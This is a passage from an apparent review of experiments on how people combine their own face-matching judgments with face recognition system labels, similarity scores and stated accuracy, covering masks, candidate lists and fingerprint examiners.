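Optimal weighting requires the system's evidence as well as its label. The predicted sensitivity under optimal weighting is the square root of the sum of the reviewer's and the system's squared sensitivities. The other four strategies need only the label, and even the best of them barely improves on copying the system, because a reviewer with a d' of 1.67 can add little to a system this accurate.

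The volunteers did about as well as people who settle every disagreement with the system by tossing a coin. Coin tossing produces an accuracy exactly halfway between the reviewer's and the system's, whether or not their errors are related. Volunteers using the four other accurate systems in the earlier table also scored close to the halfway point: 84.0% against 84.8%, 81.2% against 83.6%, 82.9% against 82.9%, and 83.1% against 83.5%.

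This inefficiency is probably not specific to faces. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people judged whether random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance was also closest to what the two least efficient models predicted. Bartlett and colleagues cite similar findings in visual search and in estimating numbers.

People probably don't toss mental coins, and other strategies can produce the same overall accuracy. The 2022 preprint *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes one candidate from earlier research, a "sluggish" version of the contingent criterion, in which people move their criterion in the right direction after each label but not far enough.

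A rough calculation suggests that volunteers in the first experiment adjusted their criterion far too little in response to the labels. It assumes a reviewer who favours neither answer and is right on 75.45% of pairs, the unaided average. If this reviewer moves the criterion by 0.3 after each label, down for "same" and up for "different", accuracy rises to 83.4%, almost exactly what the volunteers achieved. The best shift would be 2.7. The same calculation for the other accurate systems gives shifts between 0.28 and 0.36, so people seem to have given about the same weight to a system that was wrong once in 10 pairs as to one that was wrong once in 42.

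Coin flipping and a sluggish criterion predict different drops in accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs. A criterion shift of 0.3 should lower accuracy on those pairs by about 10 points. Adopting the label outright on a random 36% of pairs, the rate needed to reach the volunteers' overall accuracy, should lower it by about 27. Accuracy actually fell by about 10 points on match pairs and 12 on mismatch pairs. This favours the sluggish criterion, but it is weak evidence because only four pairs were wrongly labelled. Bartlett and McCarley also warn that any strategy of agreeing with an aid makes the criterion appear to move, so a measured shift alone does not prove that people use a sluggish criterion.

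### When the reviewer and the system make the same mistakes

The odds calculation assumed that the reviewer's errors have nothing to do with the system's, which is doubtful for lookalike strangers.

Carragher and Hancock compared the network's similarity scores with the unaided answers of 383 people. On match pairs, people were more accurate when the network's score was higher (a correlation of 0.56), so the pairs that were hard for the network tended to be hard for people too. On mismatch pairs, the correlation was much weaker, at −0.27. People easily told apart some strangers whose scores were close to the network's threshold, while more than half of them mistook some strangers with scores far below it for the same person. A reviewer therefore has some chance of catching a system's false matches, though less than if the errors were unrelated.

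The table shows how shared errors change the earlier example. The label stays 92.5% accurate and the reviewer stays 75% accurate overall, and only the reviewer's accuracy on the 75 wrongly labelled pairs in every 1,000 changes. The 45% and 96% in the table are roughly the unaided accuracies on the hardest and easiest pairs in the experiment described below.

| Reviewer's unaided accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs | Wrong labels the reviewer could catch | Pairs both get wrong | Disagreements in which the label is right |
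|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (unrelated errors) | 56 of 75 | 19 | 80% |
| 45% (both err on hard pairs) | 34 of 75 | 41 | 86% |
| 96% (system errs on easy pairs) | 72 of 75 | 3 | 77% |

When the reviewer's errors overlap with the label's, 5.4% of the answers on which they agree are wrong, compared with 2.6% when the errors are unrelated. Anyone who treats the reviewer as an independent second check will therefore underestimate the risk by about half. Overruling the label is also more likely to be a mistake when errors overlap, because the reviewer is then wrong in 86% of disagreements.

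A reviewer can contribute much more if the system errs on pairs that people find easy. A reviewer who could recognise those pairs, and followed the label on the rest, would correct nearly all of the system's mistakes. Always choosing their own answer over the label would still be a mistake, because the label is right in 77% of disagreements.

### Errors that most people would catch

Carragher and Hancock tested this favourable case in their third experiment. They gave two groups systems with the same 90.5% accuracy, each wrong on four match pairs and four mismatch pairs out of 84. One group's system mislabelled the easiest pairs, which between 89% and 99% of unaided people had judged correctly. The other group's system mislabelled the hardest pairs, which between 22% and 70% had judged correctly.

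The researchers predicted that the group whose system made easy errors would correct the obvious mistakes, follow the remaining labels and beat the system. Based on unaided accuracy, that strategy would have produced an accuracy above 99%, but the group reached 82.9%. Its sensitivity was 2.27, reliably below the system's own 2.62, and its gain did not differ reliably from that of the group whose system made hard errors.

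Accuracy fell on wrongly labelled pairs in both groups, even on pairs that nearly everyone gets right unaided. On the hard pairs, it started at about 45% and fell, so people with that system must have accepted more than half of its wrong labels, though many would have given the same wrong answer without a label. They also overruled between 8% and 13% of its correct labels, a narrower range than the overall averages alone allow.

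Wrong labels reduced accuracy more on hard pairs than on easy ones. This is better evidence against coin flipping than the first experiment's four pairs, because it rests on 16 easy and 16 hard pairs. If reviewers tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with a wrong label, they would lose half of the answers they would otherwise have got right, so accuracy would fall by 48 points on the easy pairs and only 22 on the hard ones. A modest shift of the criterion would lower accuracy more on the hard pairs, because it changes many answers when reviewers are unsure and few when they have little doubt.

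So people used what they saw, and were harder to mislead when the faces were clear. They failed to beat the system mainly because they kept overruling it on pairs it had labeled correctly. The average volunteer in the easy-error group made 14 mistakes. At most eight of these could have come from accepting the system's wrong labels, so at least six came from overruling correct ones.

Uneven exclusions may have biased the comparison between the two groups. The researchers excluded 18 of the 56 people assigned to the system with easy errors but only 8 of the 55 assigned to the other. One reason for exclusion was a wrong answer to a final question about the accuracy participants had been told. Volunteers who watched a system fail on obvious pairs may have been more likely to doubt or forget the 90.5% figure. If so, the exclusions removed people who had become sceptical, and the remaining group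 may follow labels more readily than a typical one.

### A system barely better than guessing

Real systems vary in accuracy, and their users may not know how accurate theirs is. In their second pair of experiments, Carragher and Hancock compared a system that was right on 92.9% of pairs with one that was right on 54.8%. In experiment 2a, they told volunteers the system's exact accuracy. In experiment 2b, they told new volunteers only that the system would be right on "most" pairs, which was true of both systems but gave far too favorable an impression of the less accurate one.

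Withholding the system's accuracy figure did not make people trust the accurate system too little or the poor one too much, although the researchers had expected both. The accurate system raised face-matching accuracy by 7.4 points when people knew the figure and by 7.0 when they did not. The poor system made no reliable difference in either experiment.

Carragher and Hancock took this as a sign that people can gauge a system's accuracy to some degree as they work, perhaps because they notice when it errs on pairs they find easy. A system's accuracy also affects how often reviewers disagree with it. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the system's, a reviewer who is right about 75% of the time will disagree with the poor system on nearly half of the pairs and with the accurate one on fewer than a third.

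However, the unchanged accuracy does not show that people relied on the poor system less. Its labels were right about as often as they were wrong, so following them would help on some pairs and hurt about as much on others. The volunteers in experiment 2a, for example, were right on 73.9% of pairs unaided. If they had moved their criterion by 0.3 after each label, as people seem to have done with the accurate systems, they would have been right on 82.7% of the correctly labelled pairs and 63.4% of the wrongly labelled ones. Their overall accuracy would still have been 73.9%, the same as if they had ignored the system.

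A shift as large as 0.7 would be compatible with the lower end of the 95% interval, a drop of 2.7 points. People clearly did not copy the poor system, because their accuracy would then have fallen to 54.8%. But they could have given its labels at least as much weight as other volunteers gave the accurate system's. Separate figures for people's accuracy when its labels were correct and when they were wrong would show whether they did.

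The same problem makes people seem to use poor aids better than good ones. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University in Australia, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. As reliability fell, people's performance came closer to the best possible, but only because the best strategy with a poor aid is close to ignoring it. With the 54.8% system in face matching, perfect use of its evidence would have raised the average d' only from 1.51 to 1.53, so people could not fall far short of the best possible performance.

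### One system, three descriptions

The accuracy people are told and the accuracy they experience usually vary together. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, separated them by describing one algorithm in three ways. The 94 people in their first experiment, mostly students in Germany, judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks of 48. One block had no labels. In each of the other three, a line on the screen described the system's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The researchers rotated the descriptions across the blocks.

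All the labels came from Facenet, an openly available face recognition network, which was right on 92.7% of the pairs. The 14 wrong labels were the network's own mistakes, unlike the wrong labels in Carragher and Hancock's experiments.

Kokje and colleagues analysed the answers with logistic regression, which expresses effects as changes in the odds of a correct answer. The table below gives their estimates as percentages for a typical person and a typical pair. The overall column and the other two come from separate models.

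| Description of the system | Correct overall | Correct when the label was right | Correct when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 92% | – | – |
| 95% accurate | 94% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% accurate | 93% | 94% | 79% |
| Accuracy unknown | 94% | 95% | 80% |

By these estimates, a typical person accepted 27% of wrong labels and overruled 5% of correct ones when the system was described as 95% accurate. When the same system was described as 70% accurate, the figures were 21% and 6%. The lower stated accuracy seems to have made people a little more sceptical of every label. Because wrong labels were rare, this did not improve overall accuracy. In every 100 pairs, people would overrule about 0.5 more wrong labels on average, but also nearly one more correct label.

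Even this modest pattern is uncertain. The overall test showed that the effect of a wrong label depended significantly on the description, but direct comparisons between pairs of descriptions found no significant differences, for either correct or wrong labels. Each person saw only three or four wrong labels under each description. The abstract reports the largest improvement when people had no information about accuracy, but the result for that block was almost the same as for the 95% block, and Kokje and colleagues note that the difference was not significant.

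They also report that people did 19.3% better with correct labels than with wrong ones, and that accuracy was lower with wrong labels than in the block without labels. Neither comparison uses the same faces in both conditions. Half of the photographs showed Arab men and half white men, and 11 of Facenet's 14 mistakes were on the Arab faces. Since 88% of the participants were white, and people tend to be worse at matching faces from other ethnic groups, many of the wrongly labelled pairs were probably harder for them regardless of the labels.

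The faces were easy to match overall. A typical person without labels was about as accurate as the system, so people had much less to gain from following it than in Carragher and Hancock's task, where the label was much more likely than the person to be right. On average, people with labels still did no better than the system alone. However, 30 of the 94 participants beat it in the 95% block, 31 in the 70% block and 40 in the unknown block. Since 30 also beat it in the block without labels, most of these results probably came from skill at matching faces and from luck over 48 pairs.

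Stated accuracy therefore had little effect in either study, but neither tested a large overstatement of a poor system's accuracy, which is the mistake that matters most in practice. Kokje and colleagues displayed figures of 95%, which was close to the true accuracy, and 70%, which was too low. The nearest case is the 54.8% system, whose users expected it to be right on "most" pairs. Their overall accuracy did not fall, but with labels so close to chance, it would hardly have fallen even if they had fully believed the description and relied on the labels as much as other volunteers did with a good system. A more revealing test would use a system that is right 75% of the time but is described as 99% accurate.

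## Similarity and confidence scores

A label reduces the system's evidence to one of two verdicts, but many systems can also show the reviewer the score behind the verdict. In principle, this should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the reviewer can see which labels most need checking. Three studies of one-to-one matching (2022, 2024 and 2026) and one study of candidate lists (2025) tested this idea. The results are mixed, and the researchers give opposite advice about whether reviewers should see scores.

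### What the number adds

Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.40 labels two pairs of faces "same person", one scoring 0.42 and the other 0.80. Slightly worse lighting might have changed the first label to "different people", but it would take a much larger change to do the same to the second. The reviewer should therefore examine the first pair closely and be much slower to overrule the label on the second.

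When a system is very accurate, its scores can in theory add little to its labels. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, ideal use of the system's evidence would have been only slightly more accurate than ideal use of its labels, and the volunteers did far worse than either. A score would therefore be useful even if it only stopped people from overruling so many correct labels.

Reviewers can interpret a score's distance from the threshold only if they know the scale, and police software doesn't always make the scale clear. An expert's affidavit published by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes what US police users see when they search a database. Depending on the agency's settings, a candidate may appear with no score, a percentage such as "Match 96.03%", or a whole number such as 535 on a scale whose maximum is unknown.

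### Why a score is not a probability

"Match 96.03%" looks like a 96% chance that the two photographs show the same person. To get from a score to a probability, however, the reviewer needs to know how often match pairs and mismatch pairs receive that score, and how common match pairs are in the first place. Bayes's rule combines the two:

odds of a match = (match pairs / mismatch pairs) × (share of match pairs with this score / share of mismatch pairs with this score)

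Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone tests the system on 1,000 match pairs and 1,000 mismatch pairs, and 16 of the match pairs and two of the mismatch pairs score about 0.42. That score is eight times as common among match pairs. The likelihood that a new pair with that score is a match also depends on where the pair comes from.

| Setting | Match pairs to mismatch pairs | Odds of a match at 0.42 | Probability of a match |
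|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the pairs match | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Nine pairs in ten match | 9 to 1 | 72 to 1 | 98.6% |
| One pair in 1,000 matches | 1 to 999 | 8 to 999 | 0.8% |

The score is 0.42 in every row, but the chance of a match is not close to 42% in any of them. Someone who read the score as a percentage chance would be too doubtful at a passport desk, where nearly everyone presents their own passport, and far too trusting in a database search, where nearly every comparison is between two different people.

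The pair at 0.80 is safer to call a match, but even a high score can be misleading when it comes from a search of many photographs. If one mismatch pair in 100,000 scores that high, a test on 1,000 mismatch pairs will probably find none, but a search through a million photographs will return about ten photographs of the wrong person with scores that high.

Researchers have tried to make scores easier to read by moving the threshold to a rounder number. Mueller and colleagues stretched their system's scale so that its threshold of 0.3 appeared as 0.5, and Carragher and Hancock also used a displayed threshold of 0.50. This makes the halfway point meaningful, but it also makes the number look more like a probability. Kokje and colleagues converted their network's measure of difference into a percentage of similarity, which put the cut-off at 60%. A pair shown as 55% similar was therefore labelled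 a "mismatch", which looks contradictory to anyone who reads 55% as "more likely than not". In describing their procedure, they don't mention telling people where the cut-off was.

None of these studies reports asking people what they thought the number meant, so it is unclear how many reviewers make this mistake.

### A score instead of a label

Mueller and colleagues (2024) designed a task to resemble passport control more closely than earlier experiments had. They recruited Londoners to judge 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix followed London's census. Only 16 pairs (10%) showed different people. The system, a research network from Imperial College London, got all 160 pairs right, and the researchers added no errors. They told participants that about 10% of the pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier tests.

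People saw each pair of faces twice in a row. They first judged it without help on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then judged it again with the system's output shown above the faces. In one experiment, 54 people saw only the similarity score, after an explanation of the scale and the threshold. In the other, 56 people saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both experiments used the same faces and recruitment method, but the researchers ran them one after the other and did not randomly assign people to them.

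The score and the label improved sensitivity by about the same amount. Nobody reached 100% accuracy, although anyone could have done so by copying the system's answers. The groups differed in their criterion, with the label group more willing to answer "match". This difference was about 0.57 standard deviations, a medium effect, as calculated from the published test result.

That gap also appeared in people's first answers, before they had seen the system's output for the pair in question, so the outputs on earlier pairs had presumably influenced their judgment. A reviewer's first answer may therefore not be a clean baseline for an experiment.

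Mueller and colleagues tracked the criterion of those first answers across the session's four quarters of 40 pairs each. In the label group, the tendency to answer "match" was already strong in the first quarter and had levelled off by about halfway. In the score group, the criterion fell much more gradually, and some of the drop came only after the third quarter. The exact course of these changes is uncertain because each quarter contained only four mismatch pairs on average.

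The researchers' explanation is that people learn from the pattern of outputs. The label was "match" nine times in ten, so the label group soon came to expect it. The score group saw just as many matches, but some of their scores were close to the threshold, and people could see that those matches were less certain.

Some leaning toward "match" is sensible when mismatches are rare. Someone who answered "same" to every pair in this task would have been right 90% of the time. The formula for the best criterion after a label also works for rare mismatches if β is the ratio of mismatch pairs to match pairs, here 0.1 / 0.9. For a reviewer with a d' of 1.5, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is

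c = ln(0.111) / 1.5 = −1.46

Such a reviewer would let most impostors through. The drift is a problem at a border, where a missed impostor matters more than a delayed traveller.

The second experiment by Kokje and colleagues (2026) suggests that a large part of the drift comes from the rarity of mismatches rather than from the labels. The 78 participants saw labels throughout, but they leaned clearly toward "match" in blocks where 5% or 10% of the pairs were mismatches and hardly at all in a block where half were.

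Mueller and colleagues also had 111 other people judge the same faces without any system, and the results support the same conclusion. Compared with this group, people who saw scores had a reliably higher criterion in their first answers, by 0.36 standard deviations. People who saw labels had a criterion 0.17 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not reliable. The evidence is therefore stronger that scores reduced a leaning that rare mismatches would have produced anyway than that labels created it. The comparison is rough because the 111 people had rated the similarity of every pair before judging whether it matched.

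### Confidence near the threshold

The six-point scale also allowed Mueller and colleagues to measure how much the output changed people's confidence. They divided each change by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

upward change = (new rating − old rating) / (6 − old rating)

downward change = (new rating − old rating) / (old rating − 1)

Moving from 4 ("guess same") to 5 ("think same") counts as 0.5, because it covers half the remaining distance to 6. Moving from 5 to 6 counts as 1.

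In the score group, people became much more confident when a pair's score was far from the threshold, but their confidence changed little when the score was near it. The correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for match pairs and 0.63 for mismatch pairs. In the label group, the correlations were −0.11 and 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. These people could not see which pairs scored near the threshold, so their confidence rose by about the same amount on all pairs.

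Mueller and colleagues describe the label group as relatively overconfident near the threshold. The word "relatively" matters because the system was right on every pair, so the group's extra confidence never supported a wrong verdict. The same confidence would be dangerous with a system that errs near its threshold. The score group's caution had no system errors to catch, and it may have led them to some wrong answers, since every near-threshold output they hesitated over was right. That could be one reason the two groups were equally accurate.

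### A score beside the label

In the other two studies, people saw the score together with the label. Carragher and Hancock (2022) repeated their first experiment with a different display, such as "0.75 (same)". Volunteers again knew that the system would be right on 97.6% of pairs and that it declared a match at a score of 0.50.

Accuracy rose by 10.4 points, from 76.2% to 86.6%, in the group with scores and by 8.0 points in the group with labels alone. The difference between the two gains was not statistically reliable. The published intervals imply a margin of about 3.2 points around it, so the scores may have had no effect or may have added more than five points, but they are unlikely to have lowered accuracy by more than one point. The researchers had expected scores to lower accuracy slightly by leading people to overrule the system more often on pairs near the threshold, since nearly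 all its labels were right.

The volunteers could have got all 84 pairs right by overruling the system only on scores between 0.43 and 0.57. Carragher and Hancock gave the two wrongly labelled pairs in each set scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and the nearest correctly labelled pairs had scores of 0.42 and 0.58. Nobody told the volunteers that this rule would work, but doubting scores near the threshold is a natural way to use them. The average volunteer still made 11 mistakes. The system made only two, so this volunteer must have overruled between 11% and 14% of its correct labels, compared with 14–17% in the experiment without scores.

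The experiment included only two wrong labels per person, so it provided little evidence about whether scores help people catch errors. Kokje and colleagues tested this more directly in their third experiment. Their 75 participants, all living in Germany, judged 160 pairs of faces in four blocks. They saw only a label in two blocks and a label with a similarity percentage in the other two. Six of the 80 labels in each condition were wrong. Participants answered on a six-point scale much like the one Mueller and colleagues used, but they did not first judge each pair without the label.

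Accuracy was 1.13% higher with the percentages, and the gain came entirely from pairs with correct labels. The table shows the published model's results as the chance that a typical person gets a typical pair right.

| Display | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96% | 70% |
| Label and similarity percentage | 97% | 64% |

The six-point drop on wrong labels was not significant in a direct comparison, so it doesn't show that the percentages made people worse at catching errors. But they didn't make people better at it either, even though most of the wrong labels had scores close to the cut-off, which would have made a careful reader suspicious.

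The percentages also led people to give more "definite" answers and fewer "likely" ones, and there was no sign that the increase in definite answers was smaller when the label was wrong. But they did not report feeling more confident when asked at the end of each block, nor did they rate the system as more useful.

Kokje and colleagues also found that, when the label was right, higher percentage scores went with answers closer to "definite match". They compare this with the earlier finding from London, but it is weaker evidence that people were using the score. Pairs with high scores tend to look more alike to people too, so answers would follow the score to some extent even if nobody saw it. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far each person moved from their first answer.

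### Which differences could explain the results

In London, scores made people more discriminating in their confidence, and in Germany they made people more certain overall. The experiments differ in many ways.

| | Mueller and colleagues | Carragher and Hancock | Kokje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Score alone or label alone | Label with or without score | Label with or without score |
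| Same people in both conditions | No | No | Yes |
| Own answer to each pair first | Yes | No | No |
| Mismatch pairs | 10% | 50% | 50% of the source set |
| Wrong outputs | None | 2 in 84 | 6 in 80 |
| Stated accuracy | Over 99.9% | 97.6% | None |
| Answer | Six-point scale | "Same" or "different" | Six-point scale |

Kokje and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a label accompanied the score. In their view, people who see only a score have to work out what it implies about the pair, while people who also see a label treat the score as further support for it. This explanation is plausible and fits the rise in certainty on wrongly labelled pairs, but no one has tested it by giving comparable groups a label, a score or both under otherwise identical conditions.

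Another possible explanation is the order of the task. Participants in London had already given a rating when they saw the score, so they had a specific answer to adjust. Participants in Germany saw the label, the percentage and the faces together, so they may have read the label first and never considered the number.

The answer format probably affected Carragher and Hancock's result. With a two-way choice, a volunteer who moves from "definitely same" to "guess same" after seeing a score of 0.52 still answers "same", so the change isn't recorded. Mueller and colleagues gave this as a reason for using a finer scale. Answer format can't explain the difference between the London and German studies, since both used six-point scales.

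The gain in accuracy in Germany is so small that the study's design might account for it. Kokje and colleagues swapped the order of the two displays between participants, but they don't say whether the same faces appeared with a percentage for some people and without one for others. If not, one condition may have had slightly easier faces, which could produce a difference of about one point.

### Confidence scores on a candidate list

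A score can also steer the reviewer of a candidate list toward one face over another. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested this with 149 American adults. Participants saw a surveillance image of an armed robber beside photographs of three men whom a face recognition program had supposedly found. The men were lookalikes from a reverse image search, so the right answer was presumably "none of them". Each man had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned regardless of what he looked like.

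Participants were told only that higher scores meant greater similarity according to the algorithm. The scores could not all be probabilities, since they add up to 272 and at most one of the three men could be the robber.

Higher scores made the faces look more similar to participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average similarity rating was 4.21 for the man with a score of 98, 3.58 for the man with 90 and 3.20 for the man with 84. The scores did not affect whom participants picked. Of the 110 who identified someone, 34.5% chose the man with 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84. Stewart and Kukucka had predicted that the scores would affect both the ratings and the choices.

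The ratings and choices did not match, which is strange because one would expect people to pick the face they had rated highest. The sample may have been too small to show a moderate effect on choices, as the 34.5% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The effect on ratings is also less clear than it looks. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so a tendency to favour whichever face came first would produce the same pattern. Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. Only 14% made fewer than two errors when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis.

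A second task in the same study shows that extraneous information can change choices. It used a different robber and gave each candidate a short biography instead of a score. Of the people who identified someone, 51% picked the man with previous convictions for similar crimes, about twice as many as picked either of the others. Stories may influence people more than numbers do, but an equally good explanation is that faces from another ethnic group are harder to match. The men in this task were Black, those in the score task were white, and most participants were white.

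### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

The closest precedent with professionals is a study of fingerprint examiners. Police search fingerprint databases with software that, like face recognition, returns a ranked list of candidates with scores. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) altered such lists for 23 working examiners. The examiners believed they were doing ordinary casework, so the test was much more realistic than any of the face experiments.

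In the first experiment, each examiner compared 160 crime-scene marks with lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints. Together, the examiners made 55,200 comparisons. Most lists contained no match. In the others, the researchers placed the matching print at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

Overall, position made no difference to how often examiners missed the matching print. They missed it 26.2% of the time at the top of the list and 26.3% at the bottom, though they spent longer on it when it was at the top. When they made a quick comparison, they were more likely to miss the match if it was anywhere below first place.

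Examiners made only 49 false identifications, which clustered in the first two places on the list. Dror and Wertheim suspected that 37 of these were slips, such as double clicks, but the other 12 also clustered near the top. In the 20-print lists that contained the true match, examiners made four false identifications, and each time the true match was further down the list than the print they chose.

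Dror and Wertheim take these last cases as clear evidence that rank biases examiners, but similarity may explain part of the pattern. The researchers moved the matching print but seem to have left the other candidates in the software's order, so the wrong prints near the top were also the most similar to the mark. The finding on quick comparisons doesn't have this problem, because it concerns the same matching print at different positions in the list.

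In another experiment, Dror and Wertheim widened or narrowed the range of scores on a list without changing the order of the candidates. The examiners were unaffected. Stewart and Kukucka's later study also found no effect on choices. But Dror and Wertheim's test was mild, because it changed the gaps between candidates without giving a wrong print the highest score.

### Show the score or hide it

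Mueller and colleagues recommend always giving users information about the similarity score. Stewart and Kukucka say the most cautious course is to hide all computer-generated numbers and shuffle the candidates, as some fingerprint examiners already advocate. Stewart and Kukucka would also accept showing the numbers after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

Much of this conflict arises because the researchers studied different tasks. Mueller and colleagues studied single pairs of faces, where a reviewer who didn't see the system's score would still see its label. Hiding the score would therefore leave the reviewer influenced by a less detailed version of the system's judgment. Stewart and Kukucka studied lists of faces, which the reviewer could judge without seeing a score or label for any of them.

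The advice to "always show the score" goes further than the evidence, which favours a score in place of a label and comes from tests of a system that made no mistakes. In practice, following the advice will often mean adding a score to a label already on the screen. The two experiments that tested this found either a small gain in accuracy or no reliable gain, and in the one that measured certainty, people also became surer of their answers. So little gain in accuracy does not justify making people surer when their job is to catch the system's errors.

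The evidence for hiding scores has a different gap, because experiments with random scores can show whether scores influence people but not whether people would do better without them. A real score carries information about who is in the photograph, so a reviewer may be right to give it some weight. Stewart and Kukucka's scores were random, none of the candidates was the robber, and no group judged the same list without scores, so the experiment couldn't have detected any benefit real scores might have.

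Stewart and Kukucka also argue that irrelevant information is a problem even when it leads an examiner to the right person, because the examiner's opinion then adds nothing of its own and a court may count the same evidence twice. They make this point about case details such as a criminal record, but it applies equally to a score if the court hears both the system's result and the examiner's opinion and treats them as independent. The argument is much weaker at a passport gate, where only the final decision matters.

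Hiding the numbers on a candidate list would not be enough, because the order of the list conveys much of the same information, and order was what affected the fingerprint examiners. Shuffling the list would remove that influence, but it could also make the most likely face easier to miss. The New York Police Department's system returns 200 or more candidates, according to the affidavit published by NACDL, while the fingerprint lists had at most 20. In a shuffled list of 200, the most likely face could be anywhere, and a tired or hurried reviewer might never look at it properly. None of these studies measured that risk.

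## Hard pairs, covered faces and time pressure

Most volunteers in the experiments so far judged clear photographs of uncovered faces and took as long as they liked. Reviewers at work often have to judge masked travellers or poor photographs, or decide quickly because a queue is building up. Labels may have more influence in these conditions, when the reviewer's own evidence is weak. Experiments published between 2022 and 2026 mostly support this, although some of the effect is arithmetic and would occur even if reviewers trusted the system no more than usual.

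### Why doubt gives a label more influence

Suppose a label is right three times in four and its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. A "same" label then multiplies the odds of a match by three. A reviewer who is 95% sure that two faces belong to different people starts with odds of 19 to 1 against a match. The label reduces these to about 6 to 1 against, so the reviewer still answers "different". A reviewer who is only 60% sure starts at 1.5 to 1 against. Giving the label the same weight moves this reviewer to 2 to 1 in favour, so their answer changes to "same".

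If reviewers follow labels more often on hard pairs, they may be giving the labels the same weight as on easier pairs, but making more decisions that are close enough for a label to change. Or they may be giving the labels more weight because they trust their own judgment less.

### Labels on masked faces

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) adapted the 2020 Maryland questionnaire. They again used 12 difficult pairs, a seven-point scale and labels that were right half the time. Of the 150 volunteers in their first study, 51 saw labels on uncovered faces, 50 saw labels on pairs in which a grey digital mask covered the lower part of the right-hand face, and 49 saw uncovered faces without labels.

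The table shows the results and those of a second study described below. The last column is the difference between the criterion under "different" labels and the criterion under "same" labels.

| Faces and description of the system | False alarms, "different" label | False alarms, "same" label | Hits, "different" label | Hits, "same" label | Criterion shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: uncovered | 16% | 21% | 75% | 82% | 0.21 |
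| Study 1: masked | 13% | 33% | 52% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Study 2: masked, "65% accurate" | 24% | 29% | 59% | 66% | 0.16 |
| Study 2: masked, "95% accurate" | 21% | 32% | 61% | 67% | 0.25 |

On uncovered faces, the criterion shift was almost the same as the 0.22 that Howard and colleagues found in 2020. With masks, it was more than twice as large. The increase came from mismatch pairs, where a "same" label raised false alarms by 20 percentage points with masks and five without. The effect on match pairs was seven points with or without masks.

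Changing the label also shifted average ratings more when the faces wore masks. The shift was reliable on four of the 12 pairs with masks and on one without, and the increase across all 12 pairs was reliable. The increase in the effect on false alarms was reliable too. Barragan and colleagues do not report a reliable increase for the criterion, and the published intervals imply a margin of about 0.35 either side of the 0.24 difference between the two shifts, a range that includes zero. The evidence that masks made labels more influential is therefore good, but "more than doubled" is only a best guess.

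The larger shift does not necessarily mean that people gave the labels more weight. The formula for the best criterion after a label divides by sensitivity, so a reviewer who sees less in the faces has to move the criterion further to give a label the same weight. Averaged over the two labels, d' was 1.70 without masks and 0.93 with them. Constant weight would therefore turn a shift of 0.21 into

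0.21 × 1.70 / 0.93 = 0.38

The observed shift was 0.45, and the difference is far too small for a study of this size to detect. By this rough calculation, weaker evidence could explain most of the increase without any change in how much people trusted the labels.

Results for masked faces also seemed to give renewed support to the idea that labels distract people from the photographs. In the first study, sensitivity was 0.67 under "same" labels and 1.19 under "different" labels, as one might expect if a "same" label led people to look less carefully. The larger second study gives this little support, since the two values were 0.97 and 0.94 in one group and 0.90 and 1.09 in the other. Neither study had a group that judged masked faces without labels, so a distraction common to both labels would have gone unnoticed.

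Volunteers in the first study were no less certain when they saw masks. Their ratings averaged 1.88 points away from "not sure" in both labelled groups, although accuracy fell from about 80% to about 66%. Barragan and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not notice how much they rely on the label. But the second study, with more than three times as many people, found slightly lower certainty in the masked groups (1.97 and 1.94) than in the group with uncovered faces and no labels (2.11). So people seem to have noticed some of the difficulty, though probably less than they should have.

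Tests with digital masks may underestimate how much real masks impair face matching. Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024) found in *Face masks and fake masks* that both people and algorithms were worse at matching faces in real masks than faces with masks added by computer. Surveillance images can be even harder to match. *Masked and elusive*, an article on matching video to photographs, cites earlier work in which accuracy for unfamiliar faces was as low as 29% with CCTV images, compared with 64% with better stills.

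Random labels also don't reflect the mistakes a real system would make. Barragan and colleagues cite evidence that masks cause algorithms to miss genuine matches but not to accept more strangers. The typical wrong label on a masked face would then be "different people" on a match pair, and masks did not increase the influence of labels on those pairs. The 20-point effect on false alarms concerns the opposite error, labelling two strangers as the same person, which masks do not seem to make more common.

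### Masks with a stated accuracy

In their second study, Barragan and colleagues tested whether reminding people that the system makes errors would reduce the effect. They told 162 volunteers that the computer was right 65% of the time and 172 others that it was right 95% of the time. Both groups saw this figure beside each masked pair they judged, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a question about the figure before starting. Another 163 volunteers judged uncovered faces without labels. The labels were again right only half the time, so the 95% figure overstated their accuracy by much more than any figure in the experiments on stated accuracy without masks.

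The criterion shift was 0.25 in the 95% group and 0.16 in the 65% group. Labels reliably changed the average rating on five of the 12 pairs in the 95% group and on none in the 65% group, but the overall difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Accuracy was between 67% and 70% regardless of the label or the description.

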